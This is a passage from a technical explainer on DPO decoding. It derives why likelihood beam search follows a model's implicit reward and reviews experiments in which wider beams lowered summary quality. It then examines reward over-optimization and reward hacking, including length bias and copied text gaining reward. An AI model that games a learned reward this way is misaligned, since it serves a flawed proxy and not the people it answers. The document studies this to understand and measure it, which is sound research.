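The previous section derived the identity $\beta \log \pi^* - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}} = r + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$ for each token. Moving the terms around turns each bracket in the sum into

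$$r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) = \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

When we add up the $K$ tokens, $V^*(s_1)$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so does every other intermediate value. Only the first and last remain:

$$S = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_0) - V^*(s_K) + V^*(s_K)$$

The last two terms cancel, which leaves

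$$S = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_0)$$

The value of the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$, is the same for every path and $\beta$ is a positive constant, so ranking paths by $S$ is the same as ranking them by their probability under $\pi^*$. The paper writes the value term as $-V^*(s_0)$, but substituting the identity gives $+V^*(s_0)$. The sign error doesn't affect the ranking.

The result holds for every $K$, so it applies to each step of a beam search as well as the final choice. A beam search that scores partial answers by $S$ keeps the same candidates as an ordinary beam search on the tuned model, at any width. Decoding needs no reward, value or reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the switch to beam search as a one-line code change.

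### Searching the worked tree

The tree from the previous section has four possible answers, and $\beta$ is 1. The table gives both scores for every partial and complete answer, rounded to two decimals.

| Text so far | Reward | $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $V^*$ | $S$ | $\log \pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.51 | 0.34 | −0.17 | −0.64 |
| B | 0 | −0.92 | 0.64 | −0.27 | −0.74 |
| Aa1 | 0 | −0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | −1.20 |
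| Aa2 | 1.10 | −2.12 | 0 | −1.02 | −1.49 |
| Bb1 | 0.69 | −1.02 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.80 |
| Bb2 | 0 | −3.22 | 0 | −3.22 | −3.69 |

In every row, the last two columns differ by $V^*(s_0) = 0.47$. Greedy decoding picks A and then a1, for a reward of 0. A beam of two keeps A and B and returns Bb1, with a reward of 0.69. Bb1 is the most probable answer, so wider beams return it too. Aa2 has the highest reward, 1.10, but no beam width returns it.

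A complete answer's score is its reward plus $\beta$ times its log-probability under the reference model. Aa2's reward is 0.41 higher than Bb1's, but the reference model is three times as likely to write Bb1, which gives Bb1 an advantage of 1.10 at $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the influence of the reference model, and Aa2 becomes the most probable answer when $\beta$ is below about 0.37.

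Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, state the general condition. The log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities is

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

so the tuned model can give the worse answer a higher probability whenever the reference model favors it strongly enough. They point out that this is not reward hacking, because the formula uses the true reward.

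For answers of realistic length, the reference model doesn't need to favor the worse one by much to make it more probable under the tuned model. Suppose people would choose one 30-token summary over another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The other summary becomes more probable if the reference model gives its tokens, on average, about 1.07 times the probability it gives the tokens of the preferred summary. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio has to be about 1.4. The reference term also favors short answers, as any total log-probability does.

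A wider beam can even lower the reward when all the scores are exact, because a more likely answer isn't always a better one. Suppose the tree is changed so that the reference model writes a1 and a2 equally often after A, both answers that start with A have a reward of 0.1, and both that start with B have a reward of 0. The best policy then starts with A 62% of the time, so greedy decoding chooses A and gets a reward of 0.1. But the two answers that start with A have a probability of only 31% each, while Bb1 has 34%. A beam of two finds Bb1 and gets a reward of 0.

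Searching on the log ratio instead removes the reference term. An answer's total log ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, is its reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, so the complete answer with the highest log ratio also has the highest reward. In the original tree, greedy search on the log ratio picks B first, because B's first-token score is 0.17 and A's is −0.13, and it returns Bb1. A beam of two also keeps A and finds Aa2, whose total is 0.63, compared with 0.22 for Bb1. Berdoz and colleagues base a decoding method on this ratio, but with a real model they have to restrict the search to plausible tokens.

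### When the equivalence holds

The cancellation holds only if $\pi^*$ is exactly optimal for the reward in $S$, and $V^*$ is the value function for the same reward, $\beta$ and reference model. A separately trained value model meets these requirements only approximately, and the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues estimates a different quantity. Length normalization also breaks the correspondence, because it can reorder answers of different lengths.

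Likelihood search on a trained DPO model is always guided by the reward the model has learned, however well or badly training went. As the previous section explained, every language model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With this reward, $V^*$ is zero everywhere and $S$ equals $\beta \log \pi$ by definition. The search is guided by people's actual preferences only to the extent that the learned reward matches them.

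The equivalence also does not quite cover the tree search of Liu and colleagues, although Rafailov and colleagues present it as a result about Monte Carlo tree search. PPO's reward for each step includes the whole penalty, $-\beta \log \pi + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas $S$ contains only the part with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the whole penalty, the identity gives each step a reward of $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$, and the rewards along every path add up to $V^*(s_0)$. All tokens at a node then have the same Q, so the selection formula would distribute visits in proportion to the policy's probabilities and the search would add no information. The large gains on the tone task therefore suggest that PPO had stopped well short of the optimum for its reward. Consistent with this, training PPO for about four times as many steps did not match the search's success rate.

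### Sampling and searching solve different problems

The term $-\beta \log \pi$ also makes the objective of preference tuning different from that of a search. Tuning maximizes the average of $(r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers. A search that returns one fixed answer has no entropy, so that last term is zero.

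Sampling from $\pi^*$ maximizes this objective, as the first section showed, and any other policy falls short by $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Always returning the same answer $y$ therefore costs $-\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$, even if $y$ is the most probable answer. The worked tree shows how large this cost can be:

| Way of answering | Average reward | KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Tuning objective |
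|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Sample from $\pi^*$ | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Always Aa1 (greedy) | 0 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Always Bb1 (beam of two) | 0.69 | 1.02 | −0.33 |
| Always Aa2 (highest reward) | 1.10 | 2.12 | −1.02 |

By the standard used in tuning, a beam of two does worse than the untuned model. This may not matter to a user who wants one good answer, since Bb1 has a higher reward than an average sample from $\pi^*$. But search loses some of the penalty's protection against unreliable rewards. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats guided generation as a sampling problem partly because earlier experiments had found sampling more robust when the scores of partial answers are imperfect.

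### Narrow beams can fail with exact values

In the worked tree, a beam of two was enough to find the most probable answer, but Rohatgi and colleagues constructed cases in which the width needed grows exponentially with the answer's length.

In one of them, every answer has 20 tokens (the argument works for any even number), each either 0 or 1, and the reference model picks each at random. An answer that starts with 1 has a reward of ½. An answer that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and 0 otherwise. With $\beta$ set to about 0.08, each of the 512 best answers is 512 times as probable under $\pi^*$ as any answer that starts with 1. So the best answers are also the most probable, unlike in the worked tree, and a complete search for likelihood would find them.

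Beam search discards the best answers, which start with 0, halfway through. Far more answers start with 1, and together they have about two thirds of the probability. Through the first ten tokens, each beginning that starts with 1 is about twice as probable as each one that starts with 0. After ten tokens there are 512 beginnings of each kind, so a beam of width 512 or less contains only beginnings that start with 1, and the search returns an answer with a reward of ½. For 40-token answers, the beam would have to hold more than 524,288 beginnings to keep a best answer.

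Sampling does better here. About a third of the samples from $\pi^*$ are best answers, so the average reward is about ⅔, and ten samples include at least one best answer 98% of the time. Because the reference model is uniform in this example, beam search on the exact values $V^*$ keeps the same candidates as beam search on likelihood, so both fail.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a similar example with the plain average reward, the kind of value that Mudgal and colleagues estimate. For 20 tokens, beam search returns an answer with a reward of about 0.002, while sampling in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the reward earns at least ⅓ on average. They add that beam search is better than sampling in other cases. For example, as $\beta$ approaches zero, $V^*$ approaches the highest reward still attainable, so even greedy decoding on it finds a best answer.

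He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, state a condition, called prefix competitiveness, under which pruning by likelihood is safe. At every length, the beginning of the best answer must be more probable than every other beginning of that length, by a margin that grows with the length. This condition is demanding because, if it holds and the probabilities are exact, the best answer's next token is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding already finds that answer.

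They also prove that the search can lose the best answer without this condition. Their example has a single step, where the right token has a probability of ⅛ and a wrong one ⅞. The algorithm estimates these probabilities by drawing tokens from the model, and a beam of one keeps the token drawn most often. The right token survives only if it makes up at least half of the draws. Its expected share is ⅛, so the chance of this is at most a quarter. Drawing more tokens doesn't remove the problem, because more accurate estimates still show the right token as the less probable one. A beam of two would keep both tokens once each had appeared. He and colleagues use a reward model to choose among the finished answers, and that model could then pick the right one. If likelihood also decided the final choice, the wider beam would still return the wrong token.

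## What did beam search do to the summaries, at five beams and beyond?

Beam search on a DPO model searches for text that scores highly on the reward the model has learned, so only a test can show its effect on real quality. Rafailov and colleagues found gains in a small test of one model on Reddit summaries, but later tests of other models have found smaller gains or none.

### The experiment

The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, the same model as in their study of token scores. They tuned it with DPO on the Reddit summary comparisons at three values of $\beta$, and otherwise kept the default settings of the public DPO code. The tuned models summarized 256 posts from outside the training data at several beam widths. For each post, GPT-4 compared the model's summary with the one that people preferred in the dataset.

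A beam of five raised the win rate by "10-15%" over greedy decoding. Above five beams, the summaries grew much longer on average and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues point out that GPT-4 usually favors long answers, so the extra length should have helped. They interpret the drop in win rate as a sign of reward over-optimization, in which a learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

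The strength of that point depends on the prompt GPT-4 was given as judge. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 agreed with people more often when its prompt asked it to favor concise summaries. The description of the beam experiment doesn't include the prompt. If the researchers reused that one, GPT-4 had a reason to mark down long summaries, which may account for part of the fall.

### Missing details

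The results appear in two plots, one of win rates and one of lengths. The only number in the text is the gain of 10–15%, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. From a starting win rate of 50%, a gain in percentage points would give 60–65% and a relative gain 55–57.5%.

Rafailov and colleagues also do not state how they ranked finished summaries of different lengths. The public DPO code uses Hugging Face Transformers, which normalizes beam search scores by length by default. If they kept this default, their search did not exactly match the reward-guided search in the derivation, and it favored longer summaries than ranking by the unnormalized total would have.

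The paper also gives no maximum length, which can greatly affect the average. Suppose the summaries normally have 35 tokens and the limit is 500. If 13 of the 256 summaries ran on to the limit and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise from 35 to 59 tokens. These 13 failures could lower the win rate by at most 5 points, even if the model had previously won all 13 comparisons. The average would also rise to 59 if every summary became 24 tokens longer, which would be a very different fault. Sample texts would show which of these happened, but the examples in the paper's appendix come from the study of token scores, not the beam search.

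If the five-beam summaries were somewhat longer than the greedy ones, GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries could explain part of the improvement, just as length explained part of the gain that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

### The sampling error

With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{256}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. A measured win rate of 50% is thus compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 56%.

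The gain is the difference between two such win rates, and its standard error would be 4.4 points if their errors were independent. A gain of 10 to 15 points would then be 2.3 to 3.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. A gain of 5 to 7.5 points would be only 1.1 to 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Both beam widths were tested on the same posts, so some of the error in the difference between them cancels. For example, if GPT-4's verdict changed on 30% of the posts when the beam widened from one to five, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points. The three values of $\beta$ also provide some repetition, and if they were three independent tests, the standard error of the average gain would be about 2.6 points. But the three models learned from the same comparisons and summarized the same posts for the same judge, so they provide less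 evidence than that.

The choice of five beams adds a bias in the other direction, because five was the best width on the same 256 posts used to measure the gain. If four widths were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the four measured win rates would exceed the true one by about 3 points on average. Testing the chosen width on new posts would remove this bias. Detecting a gain of 5 points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would have taken about 1,600 posts if the errors of the two win rates were independent.

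The evidence that the summaries got longer is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain or the fall, because measuring length doesn't depend on a judge. If the lengths of individual summaries had a standard deviation of about 10 tokens, the average over 256 of them would have a standard error of only 0.6 tokens.

### The comparison with controlled decoding

Rafailov and colleagues called the five-beam gain comparable to what Mudgal and colleagues got by guiding the search with a value function, but the two experiments measured different things. Mudgal and colleagues started from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model that had not been preference-tuned. They trained a reward model on the Reddit comparisons and used their prefix scorer to choose among blocks of text. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, then compared these summaries with the original model's.

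They plotted the win rates against the KL divergence from the original model and gave no percentage for summaries in the text. At a given divergence, best-of-$n$ sampling had the highest win rate, followed by blockwise controlled decoding and then IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss. These results show that a value function can improve summaries, but the improvement can't be compared directly with the 10–15% gain from five beams. It is the whole effect of steering an untuned model, whereas the five-beam gain comes on top of DPO.

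Beam search and greedy decoding would both fall outside the range of the same plot. Mudgal and colleagues considered only divergences below 10, because the tuned models show clear signs of overfitting beyond that point. A method that always returns the same answer to a prompt has a divergence equal to the negative log-probability of that answer under the reference model. For a 30-token summary whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.4, this is about 27.

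A closer counterpart is their test of controlled decoding on a model already tuned with DPO, though the task was helpful and harmless dialogue rather than summaries. With 8 candidates per block, the combination matched controlled decoding of the untuned model with 32. Its total divergence was about 5, half from DPO and half from the search. With 4 candidates, it did about as well as best-of-4 sampling from the DPO model. So search helped the DPO model, but the value function had no clear advantage over scoring complete answers. The prefix scorer was also fairly weak, picking the preferred answer in only 63% of held-out dialogue pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model.

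Rafailov and colleagues also cite V-STaR, a method for reasoning problems in which one model generates several solutions and a DPO model ranks them. V-STaR supports using a DPO model to score complete answers, but it doesn't test beam search, because the DPO model is never used to choose which partial answers to keep.

### Later tests of plain beam search

Later studies used other models and mostly other tasks, so none is a strict replication. None found a gain as large as 10–15 points, or a sharp fall with wider beams when beam search on a preference-tuned model used plain likelihood.

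Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, tested beam search on four of Meta's Llama chat models, using the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. They compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and GPT-4 Turbo also acted as the judge. Two reward models, UltraRM and Starling-RM, scored the same answers, and higher scores are better. Each cell gives the result for ordinary sampling, then for beam search.

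| Model | Beam width | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | UltraRM score | Starling-RM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16 | 10.1% → 10.2% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 1.18 → 1.14 | −5.85 → −5.94 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4 | 16.2% → 16.0% | 15.0% → 14.5% | 1.90 → 1.87 | −5.64 → −5.66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.9% → 21.9% | 22.6% → 21.7% | 2.68 → 2.43 | −5.16 → −5.66 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.4% → 34.9% | 32.2% → 35.1% | 3.83 → 3.68 | −4.67 → −4.75 |

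With 805 prompts, the standard error of these win rates is between 1 and 2 points, so none of the changes is distinguishable from chance. The largest, a 2.9-point rise in the plain win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, shrinks to 0.5 points after the correction for length, which suggests that most of it came from longer answers. Both reward models gave lower scores to the beam search answers of all four models. The drop was small except for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose Starling-RM score fell to about the level of Llama-2-70B-Chat.

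Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rewards implicit in these models do not match the preferences that GPT-4 Turbo is used to approximate. Their test also can't show whether a best width exists, because they ran each model at only one width. Sixteen beams may be past the peak that Rafailov and colleagues found at five. If so, the lower scores of the two smaller models would fit the decline found beyond that peak.

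Berdoz and colleagues tested different numbers of beams on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which they tuned with DPO on three sets of preference data (Argilla, Skywork and Nectar). They scored the answers with separate, stronger reward models. The scores changed only slightly with the number of beams, and the team concluded that more beams brought "little to no benefit". This is the closest later test to the original, since the model is about the same size and was also tuned with DPO, but it shows neither the gain nor the decline. In another experiment, on the Skywork data, scores dropped quickly with more beams, but there the beam search looked for the highest log ratio instead of the highest likelihood.

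Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, found small gains in a broader comparison. They tried widths of 4 and 8 and reported the better one for each task. On an earlier version of AlpacaEval, with the OpenAI model Text-Davinci-003 as the opponent, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a win rate of 76.4% with greedy decoding and 77.9% with beam search. This is about one standard error. They also tested summaries of news articles from two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, and measured their overlap with the reference summaries by ROUGE-L, which has a maximum of 100:

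| Model | CNN/DailyMail, greedy | CNN/DailyMail, beam | XSUM, greedy | XSUM, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no tuning | 23.4 | 20.7 | 27.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.6 | 23.7 | 16.4 | 17.0 |

Beam search lowered the scores of the untuned model and slightly raised those of the chat model. This fits the idea that tuning makes likelihood a better guide to quality. But Meta tuned the chat model with both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Choosing the better of two beam widths for each dataset also favors beam search a little.

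Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, found a clearer negative result on reasoning problems. They ran beam search with three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions from ten domains. Beam search gave no benefit at any width when they ranked candidates by perplexity, which measures how improbable the average token is. Perplexity ranks candidates in the same order as log-probability divided by length, so this was a likelihood search with length normalization.

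An older experiment shows that a model can keep improving as the beam widens. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, generated several candidate summaries with a fine-tuned model and ranked them by similarity to a reference summary. They then continued training so that better candidates became more probable than worse ones. For a better candidate $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$, the most successful version of their loss was

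$$\max\big(0,\; m - \log \pi(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y_- \mid x)\big)$$

which is zero once the better candidate leads by the margin $m$. A second term kept the model close to its fine-tuned version. Before this training, summary quality peaked at some beam width, and afterwards it kept rising as the beam widened. The tests included a set of Reddit posts. Length normalization and rules against repetition also became unnecessary.

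Like DPO, this method learns from pairs of answers, but the pairs came from the fine-tuned model's own output, and the measure of quality was overlap with a reference summary. The result is therefore not evidence that DPO models behave the same way, but it does show that training on comparisons doesn't make a decline inevitable.

### Possible reasons for the different results

Model size explains little of the difference in results. Pythia has 2.8 billion parameters and the Llama model of Berdoz and colleagues has 3 billion, yet only Pythia improved with five beams. Any decoding method may still help larger models less. On grade-school math problems, Shi and colleagues measured a next-token entropy of 1.05 for Llama-2-7B and 0.27 for the chat version. The two are the same size, so the difference comes from tuning. When a model is as confident as the chat version, a wider beam often has few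 plausible alternatives to add.

Light tuning is a more plausible explanation. In their main experiments, Berdoz and colleagues used only 10% of the training data for DPO and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model. With greedy decoding, this raised the average score on the Skywork data from 7.9 to 8.5, while training all the weights raised it to 11.5. If the plain-beam test used the lightly tuned models, their probabilities were still close to those of the reference model, so beam search mostly looked for text that was probable under the reference model.

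Lowering $\beta$ has a similar effect to stronger tuning. On the Argilla data, Berdoz and colleagues found that scores fell as $\beta$ rose from 0.05 to 5, with greedy decoding and two other methods, but they did not vary $\beta$ for plain beam search. Rafailov and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ with beam search, but their text doesn't discuss how the results differed. Those results would be the obvious place to look for an effect of $\beta$ on the best beam width.

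Meta also tuned the models differently, using PPO for the Llama 2 chat models and a mixture of methods, including DPO, for Llama 3. A model's implicit reward may reflect people's choices less directly after PPO than after DPO. In line with this, Berdoz and colleagues had mixed results when they applied their log-ratio method to PPO models.

The task probably matters as well. Beam search suits tasks with predictable output length, such as translation and summarization, better than dialogue and stories, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods. The Reddit summaries are a few dozen tokens long, while answers to AlpacaEval prompts can run to several hundred. On a long answer, the candidates in a narrow beam tend to differ only in the last few words, so five beams may explore little more than one. Translation shows roughly the same pattern as the Reddit experiment, even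 without preference tuning. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which beams of 3 to 5 usually beat greedy decoding and quality fell beyond some width.

The two studies used different judges and baselines. Rafailov and colleagues compared wider beams with a beam of one, which is greedy decoding, while Zhou and colleagues compared them with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. Beam search can beat greedy decoding without beating sampling. The choice of judge can also reverse the result. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the beam search answers slightly more often than the sampled ones, but both reward models scored the beam search answers lower. A direct replication would need to run the same tuned model at every width and have GPT-4, a reward model and people judge the same summaries.

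## Is the decline a case of reward hacking?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues attribute the decline to flaws in the learned reward. DPO fits the implicit reward to a limited number of comparisons, so the reward overrates some answers. A wider beam covers more candidates and is more likely to include overrated ones. The growth in length is consistent with this account, because models over-optimized against a learned reward often write long answers.

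Implicit rewards have flaws. *RMGAP* (2026), which benchmarks how well reward models handle different kinds of preferences, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with DPO. The model's implicit reward picked the best of several answers 31% of the time, compared with 49% for a dedicated reward model of the same size.

The appendices of *From r to Q* contain several details that the previous section treated as missing. The prompt had GPT-4 judge only which summary better covered the most important points of the post, and did not mention concision. GPT-4's preference for length should therefore have helped the wide beams, which makes their lower win rates stronger evidence that their summaries were worse. The appendices also list a length limit of 512 tokens, a temperature of 1.0 and a restriction to the 50 most probable tokens. The last two are sampling settings, so the one-beam baseline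 was probably ordinary sampling and not greedy decoding. Part of the gain from five beams may then come from choosing tokens less randomly.

The appendices also show summaries of three posts at 1, 5 and 20 beams. For a post about the writer's mother pricking her hand on a used syringe at work, the summary from 20 beams starts out almost the same as the one from five, but then continues with "A:" and copies the post from its first sentence until the text breaks off. For the other two posts, the summaries from 20 beams are about as long as those from five. At least some of the growth in average length therefore comes from summaries that fail to stop, though three posts are too few to tell how much.

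A 6-billion-parameter model that the group CarperAI had tuned with PPO on the same data showed a similar pattern. Two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, while wider beams lowered the win rate and made the summaries much longer. PPO optimizes against a separate reward model and is known to over-optimize, so the result supports the reward hacking explanation. But beam search itself could also cause the pattern in both models, and the paper reports no runs of the untuned reference model at the same widths.

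### How over-optimization was first measured

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

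They used two methods, best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO, and measured how far each had moved the model from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$ by

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This puts best-of-5 at $d \approx 0.9$, best-of-1,000 at 2.4 and best-of-60,000 at 3.2. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

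$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the PPO curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Beyond the peak, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In the PPO runs, $a$ was about the same for every size of proxy, but $b$ was smaller for larger proxies, so their curves peaked at a larger $d$ and a higher gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

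Random errors in the proxy do not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. An answer whose proxy score is one point higher then has a gold score that is higher by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

on average. With equal variances this is half a point. Noise shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore think that most of the fall comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their example is length. If longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

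### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it isn't obvious that the same thing should happen. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. They tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. The losses are functions of $z = \beta(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l))$, the margin by which the implicit reward favors the preferred answer:

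| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ |
| IPO | $(z - 1)^2$ |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - z)$ |

With all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference model and over-optimized almost immediately. The largest model was less affected, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fitted the results well when win rates replaced gold scores, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Gemma 2 2B showed similar trends on dialogue data.

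When a small $\beta$ let models move far from the reference model, most reached their best win rate after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The models in the beam search experiment had trained on the full dataset once, so some may already have been past their peak before the search began.

Among models of the same size, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often the implicit reward ranked a pair of answers correctly and the win rate of the models' summaries. They suspect the trouble lies in answers outside the training data, because many different models fit the same comparisons equally well. So accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check on a reward model, would not show whether a search could exploit it.

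### Why the answers get longer

In the Reddit data, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the others. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found averages of 37.9 and 35.2 tokens, with standard deviations of about 14. But the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the training data, and longer still at smaller values of $\beta$.

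The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length in the human comparison data, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward for answers the DPO model had written. The length bias is therefore mostly invisible in the training data and appears once the model writes its own text.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues extended this test to their models by fitting

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

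where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma$ is the average log ratio per token, and $\epsilon$ is whatever length doesn't explain. Length explained more of the variance in the smallest models, and also in models that had stayed close to the reference model. The researchers think that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies on simple features such as length. This doesn't contradict the finding that a small $\beta$ gives longer answers. A model that has moved a long way can have a larger length bonus in absolute terms while length explains a smaller share of its reward.

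Park and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the tuning objective, which adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin $z$ in the DPO loss. When the preferred answer is longer, this term increases the margin, so the model learns less from that pair. The penalty kept the average length much closer to the reference model's. At equal average length, some of the penalized models had win rates on the summaries close to 15% higher than standard DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different correction shortened answers by 10–40% and improved their quality.

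But controlling length did not remove over-optimization. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied the penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. Tuning can therefore exploit weaknesses other than length, and beam search might do the same even with a perfect correction for length.

### A small length bonus under search

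The Reddit data allow a rough estimate of the bonus, assuming that only length influenced people's choices and that the lengths of the two summaries in a pair were independent. A small bonus of $c$ per token would then make preferred summaries longer than dispreferred ones by an average of about $c/2$ times the mean squared difference in length. That mean is about 380, so a gap of 2.7 tokens requires $c \approx 0.014$, or roughly 0.015.

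The two summaries in a pair typically differ by about 20 tokens, which at this bonus raises the predicted chance that people choose the longer one from 50% to 57%. A summary of twice the usual length has 36 extra tokens, which adds 0.54 to the reward and raises that chance to 63%. If the bonus continues at the same rate up to 500 tokens, it adds about 7, which is more than almost any difference in quality could offset.

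The tuned model divides the reward by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus for each extra token adds 0.15 to the answer's log-probability, so 36 extra tokens multiply the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one by about 220. Sampling from this model gives longer answers because the end-of-sequence token becomes less probable.

Likelihood search also has to pay for the extra tokens through the reference model's probabilities. Suppose two answers are equally good and the end-of-sequence token is equally probable after both. The longer one wins only if the reference model's probability for its extra tokens averages (as a geometric mean) more than $e^{-c/\beta}$:

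| $\beta$ | Added log-probability per token | Reference probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Ordinary prose falls well short of this. If the reference model gives tokens in such prose a typical probability of 0.4, 36 more tokens lower the log-probability by 33, while the length bonus adds back only 5.4. A small length bonus therefore can't make the search pad its summaries with new sentences.

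Copied text is different, because a language model that has started to copy a passage can predict the next token almost perfectly. With a reference probability of 0.98, each copied token subtracts 0.02 from the log-probability and adds 0.15. Suppose the short summary is better by 2 in true reward, so that 88% of people would choose it. At $\beta = 0.1$ this advantage adds 20 to its log-probability, and a copied passage of about 155 tokens cancels it. This calculation leaves out the low probability of starting to copy, which might keep a narrow beam from ever doing so.

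The syringe summary looks like reward hacking, but it could be explained equally well without a flawed reward. Length normalization favors answers with a high average log-probability, and near-certain tokens also raise that average.

### From training to search

The studies of DPO changed how the models were trained and then sampled from them, so each point on their curves is a different model with a different implicit reward. Widening the beam keeps the model and its reward fixed and changes only which answer the search returns. Widening the beam could have effects similar to those of changing the training, but the training results don't establish that.

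Experiments that vary the amount of optimization at decoding time are closer to beam search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines hacking for decoding methods with an adjustable strength, such as the $n$ in best-of-$n$, where raising the strength increases both the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Hacking occurs if, above some threshold strength, the true reward falls while the other two keep rising.

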